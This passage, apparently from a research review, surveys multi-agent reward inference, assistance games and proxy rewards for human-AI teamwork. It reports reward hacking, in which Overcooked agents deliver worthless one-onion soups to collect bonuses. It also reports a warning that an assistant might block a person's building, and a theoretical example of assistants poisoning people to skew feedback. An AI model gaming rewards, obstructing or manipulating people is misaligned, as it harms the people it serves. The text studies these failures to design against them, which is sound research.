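Two successors to Dec-AIRL relax its assumptions about the team. Suresh's 2024 dissertation describes one of them, oDec-AIRL, which lets people join and leave during a task. The inferred reward depends on who is working, so the robot can weigh the benefit of calling someone in against the time it would take from them. Suresh tested it on assembling a table, where the robot positions the parts and calls a person to put in the screws.

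Six people took part, and all the trials succeeded. The participants were needed for 329 of 387 seconds in one version of the task and 272 of 348 in the other, on average about 18% less time than if they had stayed throughout. The robot had learned from demonstrations generated by a script that encoded the researchers' view of human preferences.

*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee, 2025) presents TB-Dec-AIRL, in which each agent forms a belief about its teammate's type, such as rested or tired, from the teammate's actions. Types can change, and the reward and the policies depend on them. For example, a robot that believes its partner is tired works faster until the partner recovers.

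In Suresh's dissertation, simulated teams using TB-Dec-AIRL sorted 56 onions per episode, compared with 45 for Dec-AIRL and 64 for the simulated experts. Five people then sorted onions with a real robot, and were faster with TB-Dec-AIRL. But they signalled to the robot that they were tired with a thumbs-down, and then stopped working. Real fatigue would be harder to recognise, since a tired sorter may just get slower or miss more blemishes.

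### Inferring a reward while the task is under way

MIRL-ToM and Dec-AIRL both infer rewards from recordings of past behavior. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a machine joins agents it has never met and must infer their reward while working with them. Its framework, STUN, does most of the computation beforehand.

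Before the task, the researcher describes the possible rewards with a few parameters B, such as the weights on safety and aggression. The researcher then samples many values of B and trains stand-ins for the unknown agents on each. The researcher also trains helper agents whose policy, π(a | o, B), takes both the observation o and B as inputs, so changing B changes a helper's behaviour without further training.

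During the task, the helper compares the unknown agents' actions with a library of examples from agents whose rewards are known. The method, kernel density Bayesian inverse learning, estimates the probability of an observation and action under a reward R as

p(o, a | R) ∝ Σⱼ K((o, a), (oⱼ, aⱼ)) · K_R(R, Rⱼ) / Σₗ K_R(R, Rₗ).

The sum runs over the library's examples. K measures how similar an example's situation and action are to the observed ones, and K_R measures how similar its reward is to R. A reward becomes more plausible if agents with similar rewards did similar things in similar situations. Multiplying the prior by these estimates for all the observed actions gives the posterior probability of each reward.

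For example, suppose the library contains 100 choices by cooks who prefer tomatoes, who took tomatoes 73 times, and 100 choices by cooks who prefer onions, who took tomatoes 27 times. If K and K_R count only exact matches, a stranger who takes tomatoes three times prefers tomatoes with probability 0.95. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gave the same answer, but here the helper only has to look up examples instead of solving a planning problem for each candidate reward.

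The helper should not act on the most probable reward alone. Suppose it is 60% likely that a diner would enjoy chilli, worth 1 point, and 40% likely that chilli would make them ill, worth −5. A helper acting on the most probable reward would add chilli, although the average reward for adding it is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also argue that the most probable reward cannot guarantee the best policy, and that the helper needs an unbiased estimate.

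Their convergence theorem concerns Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly updates its estimate of each action's long-run value:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [R̃(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, b)].

Here R̃ is the inferred reward, the maximum runs over the next actions b, and α is the step size. The theorem states that, in a finite environment, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal values under the true reward. The step sizes must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum.

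The weak point is the claim that R̃ is unbiased. The supporting lemma shows that, with an unlimited library and unlimited observations, the method settles on rewards that predict the right behaviour, but very different rewards can predict the same behaviour, as in the stag hunt. A short list of well-chosen parameters may remove this ambiguity, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. The main experiments also differ from the theorem's setting, because they use policies trained in advance instead of learning with the inferred reward.

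STUN performed well in those experiments. In one test, a chase, half of the team were unknown agents whose reward changed every 20 epochs (rounds of play). The helpers adapted within 5 to 10 epochs. In StarCraft, the hidden reward combined keeping one's own units healthy with damaging the enemy's.

On one StarCraft map, STUN played with 11 kinds of unknown partner, earned an average reward of 2.31, and was the best helper for nine of them. Helpers that always played aggressively averaged 2.07, and the best helper trained on random rewards without inference averaged 1.80. STUN's advantage was largest in a team that mixed cautious and balanced partners, where it earned 1.98 and the next best helper earned 1.21. On the hardest maps, STUN improved the reward by up to 50%.

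All the partners were computer agents. The library is useful only to the extent that its examples resemble the real partner, so a person who gets distracted or gives in to temptation could lead STUN to infer the wrong reward. An earlier version of the paper, *Collaborative AI Teaming in Unknown Environments via Active Goal Deduction* (2024), assumes that the unknown agents are "logical decision-makers".

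Three of the researchers have since worked on a simpler problem. *Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that estimates which task a person is heading for, based on distance and direction of movement. If the task needs both of them, the drone joins in, and otherwise it usually does something else. The drone predicted the person's target correctly 74.3% of the time and reduced the time to finish by 25.4% compared with the baselines. It infers only the person's current target, not why they chose it, though the target may be all a helper needs for a short mission.

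### What each method requires

| | MIRL-ToM | Dec-AIRL | STUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Typical teammate profiles and reward features | What each agent can observe | The range of possible rewards, with examples of behaviour |
| What it infers | A separate reward for each agent | One reward for the whole team | The unknown agents' reward |
| When it infers | After the task, from recordings | Before the robot joins, from recordings | During the task |
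| Source of the behaviour | Simulated agents | Simulated agents for feeding, pairs of people for onions | Simulated agents |

All three also need a simulator. The requirements in the first row are hardest to meet for MIRL-ToM and STUN, because a researcher who doesn't know what people want may also leave their actual goals off the list. Dec-AIRL avoids this problem by assuming a shared goal, which is reasonable for onion sorting but not for two people who want different meals.

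None of the three papers tests human strangers who have different goals, the case that most clearly requires this kind of inference. Nigam's *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* still describes coordination with unknown teammates as an open challenge.

STUN's "active goal inference" is also less active than its name suggests, because the helper never chooses an action to learn more. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, reserve "active" for observers that select informative actions. For example, a helper unsure whether a cook wants tomatoes or onions could hold out one of each and see which the cook takes.

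## Inferring a person's preferences while working with them

STUN's helper learns from whatever its partners happen to do. People who work together also exchange information deliberately. For example, a new cook asks where the sharp knives are, and an experienced one slows down to show how thin to slice the onions. Assistance games model teamwork in which asking and teaching are useful, because the helper can succeed only by serving a preference it cannot observe directly.

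### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as a two-player Markov game between a person and a robot:

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S, T and γ have their usual meanings, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions. The game begins with a random draw from P₀ of a starting state and a reward parameter θ from the set Θ. Only the person sees θ, which could be, for example, how strongly they prefer tomato soup. At every step both players act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The robot knows the initial probability of each θ, but its policy can use only the states and actions so far, not the rewards.

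Assistance games avoid a problem with ordinary IRL. A robot that watches people drink coffee in the morning will infer that they value drinking coffee, and if it adopted that reward as its own, it would get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot earns reward when the person gets coffee.

Finding the best policies for a team whose members have private information is extremely hard in general. Here the only private information is θ, which lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a single-agent problem. They imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ. At every step, it gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "take tomatoes if you prefer tomato soup and onions if you prefer onion soup". The coordinator then uses the person's action to update its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule.

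The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. Each state is a pair of s and θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| states. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so neither player has to remember how that belief came about.

The problem is still hard. If the person has five actions and θ can take ten values, the coordinator has to choose from 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, rules at every step. The reduction also assumes that somebody can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people. They leave open how a person and a robot would arrive at matching policies on their own, so the team still needs a convention.

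### Why acting as if alone teaches badly

The same paper uses an example with office supplies to show what is wrong with ordinary demonstrations. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, without further guidance. It initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

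A person who acts as if working alone makes two of whichever item they prefer. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at first but gains them 4.1 later.

In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed option is worth 51 in total, so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone acting as if alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even though most IRL methods assume demonstrations that earn the most reward.

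They tested this in simulation. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and the robot inferred a reward by maximum-entropy IRL. It then started from a random square and acted alone. One demonstrator simply maximised its own reward. The other chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) counts the features along the path, such as time spent near a particular landmark, and φ_θ contains the counts the robot would expect from someone with reward θ. The weight η sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up to teach.

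In the paper's illustration, the selfish demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstrator visited both good spots. Across 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the reward and a better policy. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the demonstrator to make a moderate number of mistakes.

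No people took part. The simulated teacher also knew how the robot learned, which a cook with a new kitchen robot would not.

### A robot that expects to be taught

People may be unable to correct a robot that assumes they act as if they were alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) demonstrates this with a building game. The game starts with one block stacked on another, and the person and then the robot add one block each. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

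Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.25. The person puts a block at the side. Somebody building A alone would always do this, and somebody building B alone would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. B still seems more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have become certain of B, so no first move by the person leads to A.

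If the robot initially assigns probability b to A, a block at the side can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes the person to be. When b is below one third, the probability therefore stays below one half.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this with a robot that assumes the person anticipates how an ordinary IRL robot would react. A person who wants B then does best to place the first block on top, because the ordinary robot will more reliably respond with a block at the side. If the person instead starts at the side, that is evidence that they want A. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot can identify the goal with certainty after one move.

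This also answers part of the objection that assistance games take too much computation to solve. When every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling, one round of this reasoning solves the game. The computing time grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player. The office-supplies game doesn't meet the second condition, since the person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to send the right signal.

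The remedy works only if people signal. Suppose people want A a quarter of the time and B otherwise. The ordinary robot always builds B, so it is right 75% of the time whether or not people signal. The new robot is always right with people who signal, but is right only 62.5% of the time with people who act as if alone, because half of those who want B start at the side, which the robot takes as a signal for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. That seems right for people who use the robot often enough to learn its signals, but the evidence is one worked example without human participants.

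*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning algorithms for both a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. It compares their results with a benchmark of about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable result. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly like T^(3/4), or like √T if the two agree beforehand on how the person's actions encode instructions. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds without an agreement and about 4 times as many with one. The guarantee applies only if the person also follows the algorithm.

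### Learning by changing what the person can do

A robot can also make a person's behaviour more informative through its own actions. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that announces its policy at the start of each episode. The person, who knows the shared reward, then chooses the best response. In the main example, the learner unlocks doors in a maze and the person moves a cart through them, so the learner in effect designs the maze when it chooses a policy.

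If the learner unlocks only the left door, the person goes left wherever the rewards are, much like the cook whose teammate blocked the onions. If it unlocks two doors, the person's choice reveals something about their preferences. A researcher with a fixed set of recordings can't change the environment in this way.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the learner could make the person's actions lead to any state with any probability, the person's best response to a single well-chosen policy would determine the reward of every state, up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. Decision theory has a standard way to infer such exact values from choices. Suppose the best room is worth 1 and the worst 0. The learner offers one door to a third room, and another that leads to the best room with probability 0.6 and otherwise to the worst. If the person is indifferent between the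 doors, the third room is worth 0.6.

Real helpers have far less power over their surroundings, so the paper's algorithm makes do with whatever policies the learner has:

1. Announce a policy and observe the person's response.
2. Rule out every reward under which that response would be a mistake.
3. Pick one of the remaining rewards, using a linear program with a random objective.
4. Work out the best joint policy for that reward, and announce the learner's part of it in the next episode.

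The algorithm acts on a guess about the person's preferences and never acts only to gather information. If the guess is wrong, the person's response often rules it out. The average loss shrinks to zero if every harmful guess can be ruled out this way. But a harmful guess can go undetected if, for example, the algorithm unlocks only the route to the room it wrongly considers best, because the person then has nowhere better to go.

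For a Boltzmann-rational partner, Kleine Büning and colleagues estimate the reward and β together from the paths the partner takes. Planning becomes harder because the best policy to announce may depend on where the episode starts, so they use an approximate method.

The experiments paired the learner with simulated partners in a 7×7 maze containing three rewards, and in random environments with 200 states. The baseline was standard IRL, which used only the partner's responses to the learner's first policy. After a few episodes, the interactive learner lost much less reward per episode than the baseline. When the partner made mistakes, more recordings under the same policy somewhat improved the estimate of the partner's preferences, but recordings under new policies helped much more.

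The partners in these tests knew the learner's policy exactly. A person would usually have to work out the robot's habits by watching it, and the paper leaves that case for future work.

### When the goals only partly overlap

Interactive IRL in this form assumes that both agents want the same thing. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows any relationship between the two agents' rewards. For example, a car and a pedestrian at a crossing both want to avoid a collision but are heading in different directions. The learner can observe its own reward but has to infer the other agent's.

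BISIRL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner interacts with the other agent and looks for the reward that best explains that agent's behaviour. In the outer loop, it adjusts a model of its own reward so that the policy implied by both rewards earns more in practice. Each outer adjustment changes the solution to the inner problem, so the exact gradient takes a lot of computation. BISIRL estimates it by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the outcomes. The computation per update then grows in proportion to the length of an episode instead of its square.

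After K outer updates, the average squared gradient is at most of order 1/√K. The updates therefore settle down, though not necessarily on the best policy. The table gives the learner's total reward in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Both true rewards known | BISIRL | Method that assumes a shared reward | IRL without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a target from an adversary | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
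| StarCraft, two allies | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Robot and human finding their way | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Computer security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

The goal was to match the scores obtained when both rewards are known, and BISIRL came within 5% of them in every case. Mao and colleagues computed both sides' policies from the inferred rewards, so a mistaken reward also changes how the opponent plays, and a higher score in the target game therefore doesn't indicate better play.

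In StarCraft, the only fully cooperative test, the method that assumes a shared reward did just as well as BISIRL. BISIRL is more useful for partners with partly separate goals, like the robot and the simulated human who have to get past each other.

### AssistanceZero and the building game

Earlier assistance games were toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types (including air). Only the person sees the blueprint. Both can move, place blocks and break them. The team gets 1 point for each correct change and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

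Some kinds of help, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. The assistant learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but was no help when it couldn't. They attribute this to a noisy reward signal, since the score also depends on what the person does and even a sensible guess about a hidden house is often wrong. Early in training, the clearest signal is that placing blocks loses points, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing.

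The best version of PPO had no memory, earned reward only for its own actions, and received extra training on placing the right blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor what the house should look like, so AssistanceZero's network has to predict both. It reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

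- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward head gives the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts the person's next action.

Each simulated sequence in the search works as follows:

1. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring those that have done well so far and those that the policy head suggests but the search has rarely tried.
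2. Draw an action for the person from the human-action head.
3. Calculate the average reward of the two actions over the houses that the reward head considers possible.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, then use the value head to estimate the rest and update the values of the actions that led there.

For example, if the reward head gives a probability of 0.7 that a particular cell should contain wood, placing wood there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At a probability of 0.4, placing wood would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant would do better to wait for more evidence.

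During training, the policy head learns to imitate the choices made by the search, and the other heads learn from the rewards, blueprints and human actions in completed games. The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated person on 1,000 episodes with houses they had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
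| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come from extra computation during the game. In a separate test, a version without memory built nothing useful.

### Which simulated person to train with

To choose a simulated person for training, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight human models. An experienced player assisted in half of the sessions.

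Two models learned to build by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three used behaviour cloning to copy the recordings of people working alone, with an assistant, or both. The last three used a method called piKL, which runs a tree search guided by one of the cloned policies, so that its actions serve the goal but still look human. The table leaves out the cloning and piKL models that learned from only half of the recordings:

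| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model predicted people's actions worst. It approximates Boltzmann rationality, which most of the IRL methods in the earlier sections assume. The cloned models predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The piKL models came close to real people in both individual actions and building speed.

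Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Training with piKL produced the best assistants, and training with the PPO and AlphaZero models produced the worst. For the rest of the study, they used the piKL model based on all the recordings.

### Results with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues mainly compared AssistanceZero with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training in which a language model learns to imitate good answers. For the building game, they first trained a network on 10,000 simulated episodes to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint. They then fine-tuned it on the recordings of the human assistant. With a simulated person, the SFT assistant built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%.

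Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, the first for practice. In the other four rounds, they worked alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order and without being told which assistant they had. They rated the SFT assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

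Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but their study had no full RLHF arm. They explain that researchers usually formulate RLHF for a single agent, while the building game has two. In RLHF for language models, people also compare single responses, and in the game it's hard to judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. They add that supervised fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

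These are fair practical reasons, but they mean the study doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. The SFT assistant was also at a disadvantage because it learned from only nine recordings of a human assistant, whereas AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person for as long as necessary.

### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to apply their approach to chatbots. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a hidden description of the user's task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and little to gain from only appearing to succeed.

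*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a language-model assistant that is based on an assistance game but needs no extra training. The method, REVOIR, keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user wants. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much those answers would improve its response. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

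Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a user wants tomato soup, and the right soup is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 on average. If a question subtracts c for the user's trouble, asking first is worth 1 − c, so the assistant should ask if c is below 0.2. But if the user can correct a mistake, and the correction subtracts k, acting immediately is worth 1 − 0.2k on average. The assistant should then act without asking if a correction is no more trouble than a question.

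The main test used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a question-answering test with a small model, where users could correct the answers, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

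Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead and that all its users were simulated. The use of simulated users may matter a lot. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained as assistants simulate users poorly, and that better assistants make worse simulators. When they switched to a model trained to write like real users, the success rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from 74.6% to 57.4% on coding and maths conversations.

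*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) comes closer to the comparison missing from the Minecraft study. It compares assistants trained on whole conversations with simulated users to one trained on single responses, as is common in RLHF. Whole-conversation training consistently matched or beat single-response training only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. Language models supplied the scores in both cases, so the study doesn't test feedback from people either.

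Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to representing preferences as a reward function also applies here. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games allow for doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this objection. Its assistant keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language and revises it during the conversation, which allows for people who decide what they want as they talk. The method still assumes that a set of goals with probabilities can represent what someone wants at a given moment.

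### When several assistants learn from several people

In an assistance game with one person, the assistant gains nothing by deceiving that person, because its reward depends on what they really want, but this doesn't protect other people. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an informal summary of a theoretical paper, gives an example in which two people each have an assistant that makes vaccines. The people want different proportions of two vaccine types. Each person says which type they prefer, and both assistants hear the answers. One assistant can poison the other person, who then gives no answer. The other assistant no longer learns what its own person wants, and its production changes.

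The proposed solution is a shared value prior, meaning that every assistant assumes that people have similar preferences. The assistant can then learn about its own person from the other person's answer, and would lose that information by silencing them. If poisoning would gain the assistant 2 points and hearing the answer would gain it 3, it will listen. Once it knows its own person well, however, the answer may be worth only 0.5 points, and the assistant again gains more by poisoning.

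In the comments on *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, one reader made this point, and the author replied that assistants might stay uncertain for longer if people's preferences change over time. Another commenter noted that in a large group, an assistant could learn enough from some people and poison the rest. The author agreed, and also accepts that the assumption that people have similar preferences may be false. If one cook wants tomato soup and another wants onion, an assistant learns little about the second cook's preferences from the first.

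Manipulation also makes a person's behaviour less reliable evidence of their preferences. If an assistant can make somebody do anything, and its objective doesn't depend on how that person's behaviour relates to their preferences, an observer can learn nothing about the preferences from the behaviour. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer can't rule it out. An observer who knows which kinds of manipulation are easy and which are hard can still learn something.

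The proposal defines manipulation as influencing somebody's actions in a way that leaves them worse off. One critic objected that almost anything an assistant says to a group will leave someone worse off, so the definition would also cover much ordinary communication.

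## Using a stand-in reward: written rules, ratings and comparisons

In an assistance game, the machine stays uncertain about what the person wants. A simpler method is to choose a score that the researcher can measure and train the agents to maximise it as if it were the person's preference. Such a proxy objective can require very little input from the person. A designer may write the whole score without consulting anyone, a user may adjust a few of its weights, or a program may build it from people's comparisons and comments. Empowerment, a proxy based on how much a person can influence future states, requires no information about preferences.

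### Scoring events

The goal in Overcooked is to deliver soups, but agents that act at random almost never deliver one. Designers therefore add bonuses for steps towards a delivery. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, examine the bonuses built into the game's simulator: 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for fetching a dish when one is needed, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Delivering a soup with three onions earns 20. Designers can also reward a convention directly, such as an agreed way of giving hints in the card game Hanabi.

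The simulator lets a cook start the pot before the recipe is complete, and the 5 points don't depend on whether the soup is right. In a layout where a counter separates the two cooks, agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All 407 were worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

A one-onion soup earns the team at most 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 points in bonuses. A correct soup earns 17 in bonuses and 20 for the delivery, so the agents would have scored higher by making correct soups, even with bonuses counted, unless each one took more than three times as long. The problem was therefore partly the bonuses themselves and partly who received them. Only one cook can reach the pot, and the other has to pass the onions across the counter but earned nothing for it. When Urgun and Gungor split the same bonuses equally between the cooks, the average return rose from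 0.4 to 65.6, or about three correct soups per episode.

Potential-based shaping would have been a safer way to give hints. Urgun and Gungor note that it preserves the Nash equilibria of the original game, which ordinary event bonuses are not guaranteed to do. A potential-based version of the soup bonus would take the 5 points back once the soup left the cook's hands.

### A language model as reward designer

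Urgun and Gungor use a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to find and repair such faults:

1. The model writes a reward as a short program with up to 12 separate terms.
2. A diagnostic program replays recorded moments twice, once with a cook acting and once with the cook standing still, and compares the rewards. A higher reward for picking up a worthless soup than for standing still points to a faulty term.
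3. The model revises the terms and tries them out in brief training runs.
4. The researchers keep the reward whose agents earn the most from deliveries.

When the model only penalised worthless soups, which was the obvious repair, the agents delivered nothing. Adding shared credit for putting ingredients in the pot raised the return to 110.7, and also crediting the supplier when a correct soup came out raised it to 128.7. In a later check, Urgun and Gungor gave all the credit for each ingredient to the cook at the pot, without changing the team's total. The supplier stopped supplying, and the return fell to 0.4.

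The final tests used five new training runs for each reward. Agents trained with the repaired reward scored 87.2, compared with 65.6 for the hand-written shared bonuses and 37.3 for a reward the same model wrote without the diagnostic program. A simpler procedure, in which the model saw only training statistics, scored 65.1. With twice as much training, the repaired reward reached 168.0 and the simpler procedure 163.1, so much of the repaired reward's advantage over that procedure was that agents learned faster.

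The method needs a new diagnostic program for each task. It produces a better stand-in for the game's score but doesn't take anyone's preferences into account, so it doesn't help a cook who would rather make fewer soups and have more room to move.

### Practising with partners who want something else

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show how cooperation can fail when a partner doesn't share the designer's goal. In one kitchen of the cooking game they use, a team can deliver soups of three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Agents trained only on the game score all learned to cook onions. When paired with a person who prefers tomatoes, such an agent adds onions to the person's half-filled pot, and the mixed soup earns no points.

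Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives simulated partners a variety of tastes:

1. List events that people might care about, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draw a random weight for each. The partner's hidden reward is the weighted sum of the events that occur.
2. Train this partner on its hidden reward, alongside a teammate that maximises the game score.
3. Repeat with new weights, and discard partners who behave much like others in the pool.
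4. Train the final agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. It never sees their weights, so it has to respond to what they do.

The final pool holds 36 partners, half of them with random tastes and half trained on the game score.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This gives limited reassurance, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour part of an equilibrium. Whether the pool resembles real people depends on which events the designer lists.

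HSP scored 278 with a scripted partner who only ever adds tomatoes, while three methods that trained on the game score alone scored between 16 and 23. Sixty volunteers then played with the agents. In free play, they ranked HSP as the most helpful by a clear margin. When asked to score as highly as possible, they reached 383 with HSP in the kitchen with the most orders, compared with 317 to 324 with the other agents. The choice of agent made little difference in the two simplest kitchens.

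HSP's final agent still maximises the game score, not its partner's hidden reward. It helps the tomato lover because mixed soups earn nothing. If a person wants the agent to keep its distance, but crowding doesn't affect the number of soups, training doesn't reward the agent for staying away.

### Letting the person set the weights

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let a person set the weights. During training, a policy receives three randomly drawn weights as an extra input, one each for delivering a soup, putting an onion in the pot and plating a soup. Like STUN's helpers, it then changes its behaviour whenever the weights change, but it doesn't have to infer them because the person sets each one to "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) or "Encourage" (1).

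Every delivered soup still earns both players 1 point. An agent discouraged from handling onions would lose 3 points by filling a pot and gain 1 from the soup, so it should leave the onions to the person. An agent encouraged to handle onions gets 3 points for filling a pot and 1 for the delivery, which is a stronger incentive to handle onions than the word "encouraged" suggests.

In the first experiment, this partner's weights were hidden and set to neutral, and 59 people compared it with a partner trained in the standard way, by playing with itself. The adjustable partner collaborated better. In the second, participants found their partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could control them. This is direct evidence about what people like, which is rare in this literature, but it covers only the three behaviours the designers chose to make adjustable. The person who wants the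 robot to keep its distance has no setting for that either.

### Comparing recordings of a team

Someone who can't put a preference into numbers may still be able to say which of two recordings is better. Researchers usually describe such answers with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(σ₁ is preferred to σ₂) = exp(R(σ₁)) / (exp(R(σ₁)) + exp(R(σ₂))).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are two runs of the team, and R(σ) is the total reward over a run. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options with β = 1. A program searches for the reward function that makes people's answers most likely, much as in IRL, and the agents then maximise that function.

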